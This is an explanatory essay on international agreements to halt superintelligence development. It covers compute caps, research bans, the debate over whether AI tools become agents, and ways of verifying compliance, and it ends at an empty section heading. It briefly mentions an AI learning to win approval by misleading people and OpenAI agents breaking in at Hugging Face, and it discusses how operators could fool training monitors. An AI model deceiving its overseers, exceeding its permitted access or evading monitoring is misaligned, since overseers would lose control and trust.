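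Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow the erosion by restricting the research that causes it. Their agreement would prohibit work that makes general AI more capable for the same compute, and work on other routes to superintelligence that might need far less computation than present methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Developers could use only approved methods for the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows.

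Restricting research follows from their premises. If capability comes from both compute and algorithms, a cap on compute alone leaves algorithms free to improve. They acknowledge that the drawbacks are considerable. They call restrictions on research normally a bad idea and expect theirs to be "somewhat broad within AI". The same discoveries that erode a cap also make a medical model cheaper to train, and a researcher often cannot know beforehand which use a new method will serve. A government would have to forbid people to publish or even pursue ideas, which is a much larger intrusion than forbidding a company to run 10,000 chips for a month.

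The restriction also assumes that people do the research. If METR is right that AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, a government that tracked every qualified researcher would still miss part of the work. Scher and colleagues anticipated this. They write that once an AI can substantially automate AI development, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train it, which requires more invasive measures.

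Aguirre accepts compute caps that would weaken more over time in exchange for a lighter burden. He expects the caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and concedes that better algorithms may make them largely irrelevant. Governments would then need rules based on risk or capability. He intends the caps to provide time to build the institutions that could apply those rules.

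## Whether tools can stay tools

Aguirre intends his compute caps to give time to develop rules about what a system can do. Those rules will hold only if companies can sell useful AI that complies with them, and if customers cannot easily turn it into something forbidden. People concerned with AI risk were arguing about both conditions a decade before ChatGPT.

### A planner that only reports

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend the institute (later MIRI), partly because he thought it had overlooked a safer kind of AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

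Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, such as journey time, given their data. A tool then explains that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent takes the action. He argued that programmers can separate these two steps in nearly all modern software, so they could build even a general AI as a tool by leaving out the instruction to act. He saw no reason for such a system to deceive anyone, because it would have no instruction to bring anything about.

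Some people had argued to Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead. He replied that, even if they were right, the remedy would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents, which is close to a hard line. But he also described how a tool could gather its own data, with programmers removing human review from each step that had proved reliable, and a company that keeps doing this ends up with an agent.

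Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that the reporting step hides much of the difficulty. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, the user may be unable to follow the reasons. Designers could tell it to produce plans that people understand and approve of, but it might then learn to win approval by misleading them. Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally takes the form of advice. A car applies stability control without the driver's approval, because waiting for it would take too long.

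The first objection is weaker where people can test an answer without understanding it. A laboratory can check whether the protein works, but nobody can try out a national economic policy that way. A government using a tool to design one would have to rely much more on the tool's explanation.

### Speed and learning

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools commercially because people are slow. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions. A company gains more from removing the overseer as the AI improves.

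Chess shows how a person's contribution can shrink. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later the machine proposed moves and people chose among them. By about 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, and people now mainly prepare openings. But people are unusually easy to remove from chess, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A hospital may want a doctor to decide on treatment even when the software is more accurate, because the decision also involves the patient's wishes.

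Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools. A system that chooses its own examples can concentrate on what it has not yet learned, and one that acts can learn from the results. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, its Go program, to predict human moves. AlphaGo then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always do a tool's job by restricting itself to giving answers, so with enough data the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

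Training a system by having it act does not necessarily make the finished product an agent. AlphaGo learned this way, yet its owner can use it just to suggest moves, and Aguirre lists it among the least worrying kinds of AI. A law could allow this kind of training and still restrict what the trained system may do. But a general model trained on long tasks learns the skills an agent needs, so a customer would have to add little to turn it into one.

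A system that only displays options can also be trained to affect people. Gwern cites YouTube, which replaced a program that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could lead users "toward a different state". The recommender is a tool by Karnofsky's test, because the viewer still chooses what to click.

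### Many services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) disputes that economic pressure leads to a general agent. Customers want particular services, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and no single service requires every ability. Companies could therefore build many bounded systems, including some agents, and use AI to develop new ones as needs arise. Together these systems could do everything a general AI could. Engineers could test each system separately and have independent systems check one another's work. Drexler also expects competition to keep each system specialised, because a system optimised for one task wastes resources if it does anything else.

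If Drexler is right, a country could ban general agents without giving up most of what they would produce. That would not remove the need for a ban, because he concedes that the same services would make a general agent easier to build, that people want to build one, and that they probably will "unless actively prevented". He also finds no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that connected services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

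Language models have since weakened one of Drexler's premises. He expected broad ability to come from combining specialised components, but a single language model can translate, write software and answer medical questions. Specialised versions are often cheaper to run, so customers may still prefer them. But a company that sells a bounded service now often builds it by narrowing a general model, and a customer with access to the general model can use it directly.

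*Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, accepts systems built from many parts if people can monitor and understand how the parts work together. No part would be close to AGI, and only the whole would be both general and highly capable. An inspector would have to examine the connections between models as well as each model, because legal parts could combine into a system with all three properties in Aguirre's definition of AGI.

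### From a tool to an agent in four steps

Suppose a manufacturer uses a language model to help it buy bolts.

1. The buyer asks which supplier is cheapest, reads the answer and places the order herself.
2. She asks for a plan instead. A short program sends each item of the plan back to the model as a new instruction, along with the results so far. The model can now work through twenty stages while she is at lunch.
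3. She connects the program to a web browser, her email and the company's ordering account. When the model writes an order, the program places it and reports back what happened.
4. She replaces her request with a standing goal, to keep the warehouse stocked as cheaply as possible, and leaves the program running.

The model is the same throughout, and its advice may even encourage the last steps. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal uses the owner's resources well, and that the AI is one of those resources. A tool asked how to run the warehouse could therefore correctly recommend that the buyer put it in charge.

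A law would have little effect at the second step, because the program takes a few dozen lines of code and a ban would mean policing ordinary programming. The standing goal in the fourth step is just a sentence, which regulators would see only if they had the company's records. Regulators could still limit how long a system runs before a person must renew its permission, and Aguirre suggests chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence.

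The third step is easier to regulate because somebody else usually controls access. A law could require banks to get a person's approval for large payments ordered by software, or cloud companies to identify automated customers. Such a law would slow an obedient purchasing agent but do much less against a system that breaks in, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. It would also fail if people approved requests without reading them, which Gwern considers likely as they come to trust the software and lose the skill to check it.

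Aguirre's proposed safety tiers can cover a model before anyone has connected it to anything. They count a system as strongly autonomous if it can do complex tasks without much human oversight, or "can easily be made to perform" them, so a developer could not avoid this classification by selling the model without the surrounding program. But the test depends on what the best outside programmer could do with the model, and that can change after release. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, but a program similar to one built around GPT-4 produces a much more capable agent when it uses a better model.

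He acknowledges in a footnote that it may be hard to create a very general and capable AI that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests limiting a model's ability to plan, or building question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the model less useful for the jobs customers most want to hand over.

### Scientist AI

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to account for the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

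The design addresses Yudkowsky's worry about misleading reports, because its training would reward accurate predictions rather than answers that please the user. It does less to prevent the four steps. The buyer could ask a Scientist AI which order was most likely to keep her warehouse stocked, and a program could place that order and ask again. Together, the program and the model would pursue a goal even though the model had none.

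Whether a Scientist AI could replace agents depends on what customers are paying for. A drug company deciding which molecule to test could get most of the value from a good prediction, but a manufacturer ordering bolts wants them to arrive without anyone having to think about them. Bengio and colleagues also propose using a Scientist AI alongside agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm, and other software would block the action if the risk is too high. That could make agents safer, but customers would still be buying agents.

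The useful test would give the same work to an agent and to a person using a Scientist AI, then compare cost and results. It would also have to show that outsiders could not turn the Scientist AI into an equally good agent by adding a short program.

### How much autonomy customers need

AI companies have bet heavily on demand for agents. Aguirre noted in March 2025 that they had informally named that year the "year of the agent" and were concentrating their resources on autonomy. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, says that laboratories build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. Both are weak evidence of demand, since companies can misjudge their customers and the book argues for a halt to superintelligence.

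The 2026 figures from inside the laboratories are more informative. Between February and August, Anthropic greatly increased the share of research tasks in which Claude did the main part, but it kept people supervising that work. Anthropic is not a typical customer, and it has a commercial interest in agents succeeding.

OpenAI's results suggest why a supervisor is still worth paying. Suppose its agents attempt 100 research tasks of four to eight hours at October's 35% success rate, and a researcher needs half an hour to check each result and always spots a failure. The researcher would catch 65 failures in 50 hours, or one about every 46 minutes. If the agents succeeded 99% of the time, the researcher would catch only one failure in the same 50 hours. A company would pay for that only if a mistake cost more than the researcher's pay for those hours, as it might in a drug trial but not in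 most office work.

On these assumptions, much of the difficult work in 2026 did not need full autonomy, because agents were too unreliable to work unsupervised. As agents became more reliable, customers would lose more under a ban.

Aguirre thinks they would still give up surprisingly little. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who judged that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained anything larger. But Webb's estimate allowed for "all kinds of fine-tuning", which could include training the models to act as agents, so it supports a limit on size better than a limit on autonomy. Aguirre does accept that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive.

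### Making tools the cheaper product

Aguirre proposes to counter commercial pressure by making the most dangerous agents expensive. The law would treat creating or operating AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous as an abnormally dangerous activity and hold developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, which is hard to do when nobody fully understands how the system works. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any of the responsible companies, which would then divide the bill among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

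A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe. An agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the evidence. Aguirre hopes companies will then wait to build full AGI until they can make it trustworthy. He prefers to start with liability because legislators could clarify it quickly, without first writing detailed technical standards.

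The incentive would partly work. A company that sells a general office agent could divide it into a bookkeeping agent, a scheduling agent and so on, each narrow enough to qualify for protection. This would move the market towards Drexler's bounded services, though not towards tools that act only when a person directs them. If a customer recombined the services, their suppliers might be jointly liable, so they would have a reason to forbid such combinations in their contracts.

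However, the expected damages have to be high enough to outweigh the extra revenue from an agent. Suppose 1,000 customers each employ five people, at $60,000 a year each, to approve a tool's decisions. An agent that made those people unnecessary would save the customers $300 million a year in total, and its developer could charge almost that much extra. The tool would be the better business only if strict liability added more than $300 million a year to the damages the developer expected to pay. Aguirre compares his scheme to the strict liability for transporting explosives and gasoline, but companies still transport gasoline because doing so is worth the cost of the accidents.

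Liability deters developers least from risking the largest harms, because they can't lose more than their assets. If the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, far more than the agent saves. But a developer with $200 billion in assets has an expected loss of only $200 million a year, so it still profits by selling the agent. Personal liability adds some deterrence, but executives who followed normal industry practice could deny gross negligence. Aguirre would also let judges order a halt before any harm occurs, but that requires convincing evidence that the danger is real.

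One of the exemptions would also cover more capable models over time. Aguirre would exempt any model below a compute threshold set at least ten times lower than his caps, or at most 10^26 FLOP for training. The developer would only have to supply credible estimates of the computation. GPT-4 would qualify on Epoch AI's estimate. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a model that now needs 10^27 FLOP, the full training cap, would fit under the threshold in a little over two years, however autonomous it was. Legislators could prevent this by lowering the threshold or by denying the exemption to general agents.

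Aguirre does not expect liability to be enough. He writes that it is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risks to the public, and he wants a regulator to license the most capable systems before anyone develops them.

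## How compliance could be checked

A licence or a compute cap works only if someone can find out what developers are doing. Within one country, a regulator can demand records and send in investigators. Rival governments have no such power over each other, so each needs another way to check that the other is keeping its promise.

The MIRI draft agreement of November 2025 illustrates what checking compliance would involve. Scher and colleagues wrote it in treaty language, in enough detail to specify how many hours a country has to open a suspected site.

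### The MIRI draft from signature to withdrawal

The United States and China would join first and form an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. The council would act only by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes signing awkward. The draft's commentary suggests Taiwan could declare itself bound by the rules and accept inspections without becoming a member.

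Each member then has 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and gather these clusters into declared sites. The member gives the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and updates it every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Members must give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

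The draft's appendix sets a slower timetable for smaller clusters. Monitoring would begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100. Finding the rest would take up to two years, so a cluster of 90 chips could break the 120-day rule for more than a year before anyone expected to find it.

Inspectors continuously monitor the declared sites. Medium-sized training runs need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. The inspectors mainly have to count chips and operations and check the training methods. They don't have to judge whether a model is superintelligent, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

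A member that suspects an undeclared site can request a challenge inspection. The host country must open the site within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. However, the council must approve each inspection by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for the country under suspicion. As long as the council consists of the United States and China, either could block an inspection on its own territory.

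Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a refusal could still count as a sign of a violation, as a country's failure to cooperate does in nuclear inspections. The veto also matters less if both governments want the agreement to succeed, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of possible checks, assumes they do.

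The agreement has no end date, but members review it every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in making AI do what people intend, and governments have controlled misuse. A member can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

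A government that leaves an agreement in order to build superintelligence has little reason to give up its hardware first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build and mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

### Chip records

Sales records can show who bought AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming the owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

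Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers about three million chips, only about 15% of the total, though its researchers did not look for small sites. Smuggled chips are harder still to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The supply chain depends on ASML, TSMC and three producers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop producing AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is workable at present. Tracking new chips would not cover the chips people already own, and China's own chip industry would have to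 accept the same inspectors.

### Satellites and electricity records

Large data centres are visible from space and use a great deal of electricity. Satellite and electricity monitoring both exist today, but they work much less well on small sites. The descriptions in the table come from Koopmanschap and Barten and from Scher and colleagues. The times assume the same chip speed as the earlier calculations.

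| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP (MIRI limit) | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre's cap) | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 790 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 79 years | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days | 7.9 years | Large cooling plant on an unusually small building |
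| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 289 days | A very large site with its own electricity infrastructure |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10,000 H100s. They rely on a classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They warn that this is a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A government trying to hide a data centre might conceal one with well over 10,000 chips, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

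Electricity records have a similar weakness. A power company would notice a 10 MW load, but it could belong to a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Inspectors would have to visit to find out, and Scher and colleagues would send them even to aluminium smelters. A 100-chip site uses only about as much power as any one of millions of mid-sized businesses.

A lower limit covers weaker models, but governments then have to search for much smaller hidden sites. Under Aguirre's cap, breaking the limit within a year would take around 100,000 chips, and a site that large is hard to hide. Under the MIRI draft, 1,000 chips are enough to break the limit in a month. The million unaccounted-for chips could in principle fill a thousand sites of that size, though most of those chips probably have ordinary owners.

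### Inspectors on site

On-site inspection needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and that periodic visits cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest inspections, which combine short-notice visits with tests of the hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

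An inspector visiting a site can tell whether it is a data centre, count the chips and check their serial numbers against the register, but cannot tell by looking whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

### Mechanisms built into chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early design in which chips would store evidence of the training done on them. Software on each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep records showing how its declared training run produced those weights. An inspector could later retrieve the copies and check them against the records. Shavit also wanted governments to monitor the chip supply so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. The system would not cover consumer devices.

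Later proposals add chips that report their location, stop working without a renewed licence, or exchange data with other chips too slowly for large-scale training. Existing chips would need new software to report their location, and an owner who wanted to hide chips could choose not to install it. Scher and colleagues also doubt that the security of current chips would withstand a determined government.

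Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would need two to five years to build mechanisms that could withstand a capable state that fears getting caught. Less secure versions could be ready in months. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought the two to five years still lay ahead. They hope that fitting the mechanisms to existing chips would take another one to two years. On those figures, secure chips would be in place between late 2028 and late 2032. Until then, the draft relies on inspectors at the sites, and if they cannot be sure what the chips are doing, the owner must switch the chips off.

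### What a declared data centre is computing

Inspectors could check compliance from outside the chip without waiting for new chips. The operator would declare which jobs its chips ran, and inspectors would rerun a sample of those jobs on computers they trust to see whether the results match. They would then compare the total declared computation with an estimate based on the site's power use. If the site used far more power than its declared jobs needed, it may also have run undeclared ones.

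Baker and colleagues combine such sensors with devices that intercept data passing between chips, security features in the chips themselves, interviews with staff, whistleblowers and national intelligence. They expect that each of the six layers could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. But until researchers make substantial progress, a cheat could probably get around the layers that depend on hardware. The design also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out many sites that would matter under the MIRI draft.

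Harack and colleagues published another broad plan in 2025, for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including this one and Baker and colleagues' plan. Of these two plans, they list inspections of chip factories only in the Oxford plan and rerunning declared jobs only in Baker and colleagues' plan. Across all eight, they found more attention to preventing cheating at known sites than to finding hidden ones.

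Some of the missing sensors now exist as laboratory prototypes. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, which here meant running a small language model or sitting idle. Software learned the patterns in those recordings and raised an alarm when the current looked different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds.

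The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raise one together, since a large training run uses many chips at once. Kimpson did not test this on a cluster, or against an operator who adjusts a disguise to fool the monitor. He also found that an operator who tampers with the original recordings can make the monitor miss training without raising any alarm.

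Inspectors may not get close enough to attach a probe to every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers metering the whole facility instead. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. In a simulated data centre, an outside meter could detect this rhythm, and hiding it took substantial resources. The result applies to training in which the chips work in step.

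A power meter is less useful for measuring how much computation took place, because the same power can support different amounts of it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the undeclared computation consistent with a given power record. Network traffic can provide separate evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data entering and leaving a whole cluster, which inspectors could later use to check the operator's declarations. Neither method would find an undeclared data centre.

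Most of these checks are for catching the training of new models. Scher and colleagues consider it much harder to tell whether an existing model is doing something dangerous. A chip may behave almost exactly the same way whether the model running on it is helping a user design a better AI or write a novel.

### Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers

Finding hidden sites would fall mainly to intelligence agencies. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each continue spying and satellite surveillance, and members would promise not to obstruct one another's satellites. Baker and colleagues point out that a country can gather intelligence without permission, but that others may find its conclusions hard to verify. For example, if American evidence of a secret Chinese site came from an agent inside it, Washington could not show that evidence to other members without endangering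 the agent.

Secret projects also need staff, some of whom may object. The MIRI draft would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, and their family. It would also cancel secrecy clauses in employment contracts, provide anonymous reporting channels and require member states to offer asylum. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use now, but they can't say how well these would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

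The more people know about a project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each of 200 people has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people it is 18%. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so these chances could be much lower in practice. But a data centre needs builders, electricians and suppliers as well as researchers, and vetting all of them is difficult.

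### The secrecy problem

An inspector who sees enough to verify a declaration may also see a company's or an army's most closely guarded secrets. The MIRI draft requires the developer to submit all its code and training data for review before a medium-sized training run. These could include medical records, trade secrets and, at a government site, military information. An inspector who learns a better training method could also take it back to their own country, spreading knowledge the agreement is meant to restrict.

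Scher and colleagues propose supervising inspectors while they read the data, logging their access and forbidding them to take storage devices away. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. That might persuade armed forces to accept the agreement, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of its most secret sites.

Another article weakens these protections by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, this means that if a French company submitted its code to the technical body for approval, both governments would get it. The draft requires inspectors on challenge inspections to pass on only relevant information, but it sets no similar limit for the technical body's own files.

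The register is also sensitive because it shows each government where the other keeps its most important chips. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because concentrated chips are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, but military planners could see it as a reason not to sign.

Baker and colleagues want machines to do as much of the checking as possible. Both sides would examine the sensors and network devices before installing them. The analysis would run on a small, separate cluster of computers that both sides could physically guard, and inspectors would not need direct access to the model or the data. Such clusters are part of the infrastructure that they say still has to be built. If a device can also shut down chips, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

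A current probe like Kimpson's avoids much of the problem, because it records electricity and never reads code or weights. But it only shows whether the current looks like that of permitted work. An inspector couldn't use it to check, for example, whether a training run used an approved method, which the MIRI draft also requires.

### Checking a ban on research

The MIRI draft's research ban is much harder to check than its limits on training, because training a large model takes chips and electricity, while finding a cheaper way to train one may take only a few people and an ordinary computer.

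The draft restricts research on better or cheaper training methods, on training that could escape monitoring, on making AI chips and on designing more efficient ones. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity, so it is easier to hide. The technical body would decide which research to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish the forbidden work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

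Checks would focus on people. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects and keep track of their employers. They could also place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research. The workload depends on how many people they need to watch. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Interviewing all 5,000 once a year would mean about 20 interviews each working day. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and interviewing all of them would mean 280 interviews a day. Tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI, far too many to interview.

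An interview also works only if the person tells the truth or inspectors can detect the lie. Finding an unapproved technique in the code for a monitored training run would be better evidence. However, researchers could test new ideas in runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval, and nobody would examine that code.

Scher and colleagues expect the ban to work mostly because researchers want legal jobs and normal careers. That seems plausible for most of them. A ban on publishing would also slow those who continued in secret, since they could no longer learn from thousands of colleagues. But it would remove the papers that outsiders use to learn how fast the field is moving.

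AI itself could do some of the forbidden research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much, but a year later Claude was doing the main part of the work on about a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks. To enforce the ban on research done by such models, inspectors would have to look at what people ask AI to do, including in private conversations with commercial products. The secrecy problem would then affect AI developers' customers as well as the developers.

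The draft includes one indirect test of whether the research ban is working. The technical body can check whether legally trained models become more capable for the same amount of computation. If they do, someone is still finding better methods, and the body can lower the compute limits. But the test would detect only improvements that reach declared models, and people running a secret project would have strong reasons to hide their discoveries.

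## Why rival states and companies would keep or break the line

Whether a government wants to keep an agreement depends on how dangerous it thinks the forbidden AI is and what it expects its rivals to do. Inspectors can report that it is hiding a data centre, but they can't make it want to comply.

### Two rivals and one line

Suppose two governments each choose whether to keep the line or cross it by building the forbidden AI. The numbers are illustrative. If both keep the line, each gets 0. The first to build an AI that works gets 10, and its rival gets −10. If the AI escapes control, both get −90. If both cross, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first AI counts. The table gives the average result for the government making the choice.

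| Chance of catastrophe | Choice | If the rival keeps the line | If the rival crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Keep | 0 | −14 |
| | Cross | 5 | −4.5 |
| 20% | Keep | 0 | −26 |
| | Cross | −10 | −18 |

At 5%, each government does better by crossing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cross and end up with −4.5 each, when they could have had 0 by keeping the line. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back will fail here unless somebody enforces it. At 20%, a government loses by crossing if its rival keeps the line, so its only reason to cross is the fear that the rival will. In this assurance game, good evidence that the rival will keep the line is enough to stop a government from crossing.

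The change comes at a 10% risk, where a 90% chance of gaining 10 balances a 10% chance of losing 90. Experts disagree about whether the risk is that high. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

One optimistic government is enough to start a race. If it puts the risk at 5%, it will cross the line whatever its rival does. A rival that puts the risk at 20% and expects this does better by crossing too, because its payoff is −18 if it crosses and −26 if it doesn't.

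How much assurance a government needs also depends on the risk. At a 20% risk, it should keep the line if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same, but at a 12% risk that threshold rises to 81%. Inspections therefore matter most when both sides think crossing is only a slightly bad bet.

If the rival is already crossing, a worse catastrophe would not change which choice is better for the government. It faces the same risk whether it keeps the line or crosses, so both results in the right-hand column would fall by the same amount. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the race to AGI: when the winner gains a large advantage, rivals race however great the shared catastrophe would be. The example's result depends on assuming that a second project adds no danger. If each project carries its own 20% risk, the combined risk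 is 36%. Crossing second is then worth −32.4, so the government should keep the line even though its rival is breaking it.

Others dispute how much there is to gain from crossing the line. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that people who favour racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma but may overestimate its benefits, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If a successful crossing were worth 2 instead of 10, crossing would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 2%. Aaron Scher of MIRI, like the British bill's sponsor, sees nothing to gain from being the first to build a misaligned superintelligence. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he contrasts it with a nuclear weapon, which gives its owner an advantage over opponents.

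Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects states to treat AGI like earlier information technologies, for which they have accepted informal arrangements at best. The harms are intangible and the uses ambiguous, so leaders feel less urgency about controls, especially if controls mean giving up a national advantage.

### When one state is ahead

The example treats the rivals as equals, but in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow one state to lead. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a state that pauses avoids this risk but moves more slowly. They then calculate how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of winning safely, for each state to prefer pausing.

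Their formulas give a threshold of about 1.6 for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, if the states know fairly well what building superintelligence requires. Above that, each will pause if the other does, and above about 8.9, each will pause even if the other races. Between the two, each must trust the other to pause.

The result is different if one state has an 88% chance of winning when both do the same thing. The leader pauses, even if its rival keeps racing, once a catastrophe would be about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The follower has less to lose from cutting corners and won't pause until a catastrophe would be about 3.6 times as bad. In between, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

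The preprint, whose authors include Aguirre, concludes that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. But in its model, a state that pauses can still win later, and safely, so it gives up only speed. That fits a ban meant to end when the science is ready. If nobody expects that to happen for decades, the leading state has much more to lose by pausing than it does in the model.

### The chance of getting caught

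Where crossing pays, the other parties have to make it more expensive. A government will not cheat if

p × L > (1 − p) × G

where p is the chance that others catch it, L is what it then loses, and G is what it gains if nobody notices. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 10, the chance of detection has to exceed 50%. A penalty of 40 brings that down to 20%.

The penalty deters cheating only if other governments are likely to impose it. Suppose a government gains 10 if it cheats unpunished and loses 20 if it is punished. If inspectors have a 60% chance of catching it and punishment always follows, the expected gain is 4 and the expected loss is 12, so cheating is a bad idea. If other governments act on only a quarter of the cases they discover, the chance of punishment falls to 15%. The expected gain rises to 8.5 and the expected loss falls to 3, so cheating becomes worthwhile. A government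 that can block action in the council, as the United States and China could under the MIRI draft, would see that it is less likely to be punished.

Detection also has to come early. A state that already has a working superintelligence may be able to ignore any penalty.

### A race between several teams

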